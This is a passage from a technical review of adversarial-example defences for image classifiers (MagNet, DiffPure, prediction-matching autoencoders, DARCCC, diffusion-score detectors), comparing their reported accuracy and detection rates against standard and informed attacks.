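On MNIST, MagNet used only reconstruction error and the reformer. Its accuracy was above 99% on every attack except Carlini-Wagner L0, where it was 92.0%. Some of these attacks were too weak to test MagNet well. For example, FGSM with a limit of 0.005 left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate, and MagNet raised that to 100%.

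The two parts of MagNet also explain its window of opportunity, the dip in performance at middling attack confidence. In that range, the reformer works less well than it does at low confidence, and the detectors work less well than they do at high confidence, so each part deals with only some of the images. If the detectors reject half the images and the reformer corrects 60% of the rest, 20% of the attacks succeed. In Meng and Chen's test on CIFAR-10, performance stayed above 80% even at its lowest point. They believe the same dip exists on MNIST, but that the classifier and MagNet are strong enough there to hide it.

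MagNet lowers accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the share of clean images misclassified or rejected rises from 9.4% to 13.2%, a 40% increase, though Meng and Chen call both reductions in accuracy small. The reformer and the detectors probably both contribute to the drop in accuracy. Eight similar reformers without detectors had accuracies between 88.7% and 89.3%, and the three detectors' thresholds together allow them to reject up to 2.5% of clean images.

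Later defences have used a diffusion model as the reformer. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the image's class recognisable. Standard attacks had limited success against DiffPure because it denoises in many random steps, which makes gradients unreliable and slow to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) presented an attack designed for this denoising process and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 47%.

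*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) retested DiffPure against a white-box attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Accuracy was 48% on adversarial images and 90% on clean ones. On the harder ImageNet dataset, *NADD* (2026) reports 44% accuracy on adversarial images for a newer version of the method. MagNet's reformer, used alone, fell to almost 0% accuracy against a white-box attacker, but that attack had no fixed size limit, so the figures are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues attacked detectors of AI-generated images, and purification failed to protect those too.

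### Combining the error with the change in prediction

In MagNet, each detector has its own threshold. Liu and colleagues, in *Nowhere to Hide*, instead combine the mean squared reconstruction error of one small autoencoder with the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for x and r(x). They fit an isolation forest to these pairs of numbers for clean images. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. Neither the autoencoder nor the forest needs adversarial examples for training.

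On CIFAR-10, reconstruction error alone separated PGD images, but not Carlini-Wagner images, from clean ones. The divergence was unusually large for most Carlini-Wagner images. It was ordinary for PGD images because the classifier was just as wrong about their reconstructions.

The combined detector caught every FGSM, PGD and iterative-gradient image on CIFAR-10, 83% of DeepFool images and 79% to 85% of Carlini-Wagner images. In a separate comparison at ε = 8, it caught every FGSM and PGD image, while MagNet caught fewer than 1%. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, which led the combined detector to reject 10% of clean images and MagNet to reject 0.8%. The false positive rate is imprecise because there were only 100 clean test images.

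The results on ImageNet were much weaker. The detector caught 61% of DeepFool images and between 60% and 84% of Carlini-Wagner images. The published precision, meaning the share of rejected images that were adversarial, implies a high false positive rate. If the tests used as many adversarial images as clean ones, the detector rejected about 28% of clean images in most tests and nearly half in the Carlini-Wagner tests. One possible cause is that, on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues replaced the divergence with a check of whether reconstruction changed the predicted class, which can also happen with clean images, particularly when there are 1,000 classes.

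The attackers in these experiments knew the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who also knew the detector would have to keep both numbers in the normal range, and Liu and colleagues did not test how hard that is.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reconstructs the features of a classifier's layers and measures the error at each layer. Clean images had fairly even errors across layers, whereas several attacks produced sharp peaks at one or a few layers. The paper also measured how far altering an image shifted its features at each layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the shift exceeded its normal limit at one or more layers for an average of 88% of adversarial images, compared with 3.6% of images that had only been cropped, flipped or given random noise. Reconstructing features therefore helps detect small perturbations, but some Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack images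 stayed within the limit at every layer, so the detector includes a second test to catch them.

### Training the autoencoder on the classifier's outputs

An autoencoder trained on pixels has no reason to preserve what the classifier responds to, or to remove what an attacker adds. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, drop the pixel loss altogether. They hold the classifier fixed and train the autoencoder on clean images to minimise

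D(P‖Q),

where P and Q are again the classifier's outputs for x and r(x). The reconstruction does not have to resemble the input, and to a person it may look like noise. They argue that a perturbation tailored to the surroundings of x will not work in the distant region of pixel space where r(x) lies.

The same divergence is also the detection score, with a threshold set on clean images. If an input's score is above the threshold, the system uses the classifier's answer for r(x). Otherwise it uses the answer for x, so most clean images avoid the damage a reformer can do. The documentation for the open-source version, Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, suggests a threshold that flags about 5% of the training images even if all of them are normal, because some may have high scores if the classifier mislabels them or they happen to look adversarial.

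Vacanti and Van Looveren compared the two kinds of training on adversarial images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the same autoencoder design for both.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy without defence | Autoencoder trained on pixels | Autoencoder trained on classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
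| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |

The last row understates how well training on pixels can work. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that an autoencoder trained on pixels copies the perturbation along with the image, but theirs compresses a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 40, so it cannot copy much fine detail. Accuracy stayed between 16.2% and 16.6% for every attack they tried, at every strength, which suggests that ResNet-56 could not recognise the blurred reconstructions, whether or not they contained a perturbation. A wider autoencoder like MagNet's would keep more detail. The table still shows that training on the classifier's outputs can preserve class information in a very short code.

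Against oblivious attackers, which the paper calls grey-box, the score had an AUC of 0.999 for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56. For SLIDE, an attack that limits the L1 norm, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.89.

Unlike the raw error, the score also reflects whether a change affects the classifier's prediction. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested it on CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and other ordinary corruptions. When the damage turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as when the prediction stayed the same.

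They also ran a white-box attack that searched for images whose reconstructions the classifier would get wrong. It reduced accuracy on the reconstructions to almost 0%, but the classifier was still right about the altered images themselves more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. The system uses the reconstruction only when the detector flags an image, so an image of this kind causes an error only if it is flagged. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, so the AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73 that they report for it are little evidence of how well the detector resists evasion. To evade the detector, an attacker would make the classifier give the same wrong answer for x and r(x), which would lower the score.

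They point out that the attack transferred poorly. When they replaced the autoencoder with a version of itself from earlier in training, accuracy on the reconstructions recovered to 68% for Carlini-Wagner and 74% for SLIDE. They suggest combining several such versions. Meng and Chen had found similarly poor transfer between MagNet's autoencoders, and Carlini and Wagner overcame it by attacking several copies at once.

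### Reconstructing from the predicted class

An ordinary autoencoder doesn't use the classifier's label, so it can reproduce an altered 4 as a 4 even when the classifier has labelled it a 9. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) makes the reconstruction depend on the label. Its classifier is a capsule network, which has a group of units for each class. The group for 9s, for example, represents whether the image shows a 9 and what kind of 9 it is. A second network reconstructs the image from the outputs of the predicted class's group, with all other outputs set to zero. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, the reconstruction tends to look like a 9 and so differ clearly from the input.

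This measures distance to the manifold of the predicted class instead of the manifold of all clean images. A perturbation can reduce that distance by at most its own length. If a clean image of a 4 is a distance of 5 from the nearest image of a 9, an attack of length 1.5 leaves it at least 3.5 away. An ideal detector of this kind would therefore have a strong signal even for tiny perturbations and for adversarial inputs on the manifold of 4s. Frosst and colleagues similarly note that their method does not assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold.

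In practice, the reconstruction network may be able to produce images other than convincing 9s, and an attacker can change the numbers it receives. Frosst and colleagues therefore built an attack that fools the classifier and lowers the reconstruction error at the same time. Qin and colleagues strengthened it by alternating between changing the image to increase the classifier's error and changing it to reduce the reconstruction error for whatever class the classifier now predicts.

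The table gives the share of attacks that changed the prediction to any wrong class and escaped detection. The threshold allowed 5% false positives. SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other two datasets.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, informed attack | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, informed attack | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, informed attack |
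|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0% | 37.9% | 51% | 75.5% | 68% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary network, predicted class only | 0% | 87.7% | 24% | 86.0% | 89% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary network, all classes | 0% | 70.5% | 34% | 90.0% | 92% | 99.9% |

The method worked well against standard PGD only on MNIST. On SVHN, 94% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on the capsule network succeeded and went undetected, even though they were not designed to evade the detector.

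Reconstructing from only the predicted class did not consistently help ordinary networks. Against the informed attack on MNIST, the ordinary network that did this performed worse than the one that used all classes. Most of the capsule network's advantage against this attack therefore seems to come from the capsule design.

Qin and colleagues argue that the capsule network's failures are less serious than they look, because many of the images from successful attacks had come to resemble the target class. When they tried to turn SVHN digits into zeros, several of the results looked like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, an ankle boot could become a sandal or a sneaker but hardly anything else. If a person would also read the altered image as a zero, it is no longer an adversarial example. But they acknowledge that some of the images were still adversarial in the usual sense, and they did not ask people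 to label the images, so we don't know how much of the 97.5% this resemblance explains.

They also doubt that the method would extend to more complex photographs, partly because L2 distance is a weak measure of similarity. The predicted class gives little information about the background, so it makes little sense to reconstruct a whole street scene from the numbers for "dog".

### Comparing an input with its denoised version

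A diffusion model's denoiser works at many noise levels, so a detector can measure how far the denoiser moves an input at each one. By the Tweedie–Miyasawa identity, the displacement at noise level σ is σ² times the score of the blurred data. The noise level determines which directions contribute to the error, so the detector may miss a deviation at one level that it would catch at another.

For example, suppose clean images vary by 0.01 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. As before, an ideal denoiser removes a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of a displacement in a direction where clean images vary by τ. The table shows the error after two attacks as a multiple of the typical clean error, assuming that the squared attack size and the squared clean variation add.

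| Attack | Error at σ = 0.01 | Error at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in the direction with little variation | 5.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 in the direction with more variation | 1.2 times | 3.1 times |

The low noise level detects the first attack, and the higher one detects the second. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tests a related idea on real images, using the length of the score to decide how much noise to add to each image before purification. When the score was measured at only one noise level, accuracy on adversarial images was 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points lower than with the same defences without per-image adjustment. The paper concludes that a single score is too sensitive to the noise level to fully separate clean and adversarial images. This is modest evidence, because some of the drops are within the variation between runs.

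Kaul and colleagues included a 2023 method called the Multiple Perturbation Detector in their comparison. It appears to be EPS-AD, which averages the score over many noise levels and compares the result with averages for clean images. On CIFAR-10, with six attacks and two classifiers, they report F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.96 for the Multiple Perturbation Detector and between 0.01 and 0.78 for MagNet. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into a number between 0 and 1. Some of their other figures for MagNet are inconsistent, but the difference here is large. The attacks did not target either detector.

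An informed attacker may do much better. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe an earlier diffusion-based detector as vulnerable to attacks that themselves use diffusion models. Their own method tests a batch of inputs together instead of judging each image separately. It checks whether the classifier's features are spread out differently from those of clean images, and whether they respond differently to added noise. With batches of ten adversarial images, it almost always detected perturbations of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an attack designed against it. However, a batch test cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, and a harmless change in the kind of images users send can also trigger it.

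*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tested a diffusion-based detector against an informed attacker, though not on an image classifier. It studied LingBot-VA, a world model that generates video frames of the likely future before choosing an action, and the attack corrupts those frames. The detector measures the size of the model's own denoising correction at low noise levels, so it needs neither a separate autoencoder nor a clean copy for comparison.

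The detector's AUC was 0.89 for the smallest perturbations, ε = 0.1, and 1.00 for perturbations two and four times as large. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 62% of the smallest perturbations and all of the larger ones. Simple statistics, such as the largest value in the model's internal code, did no better than guessing. The informed attacker tried to corrupt the frames while lowering the detector's score. As the score fell, the measured corruption also fell, from 0.279 to 0.064.

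The paper concludes that an attacker cannot both evade the detector and corrupt the frames, because frames that evade the detector must lie on the manifold, and frames on the manifold are not corrupted. This conclusion does not extend to image classifiers, for which Stutz and colleagues found misclassified images on the manifold.
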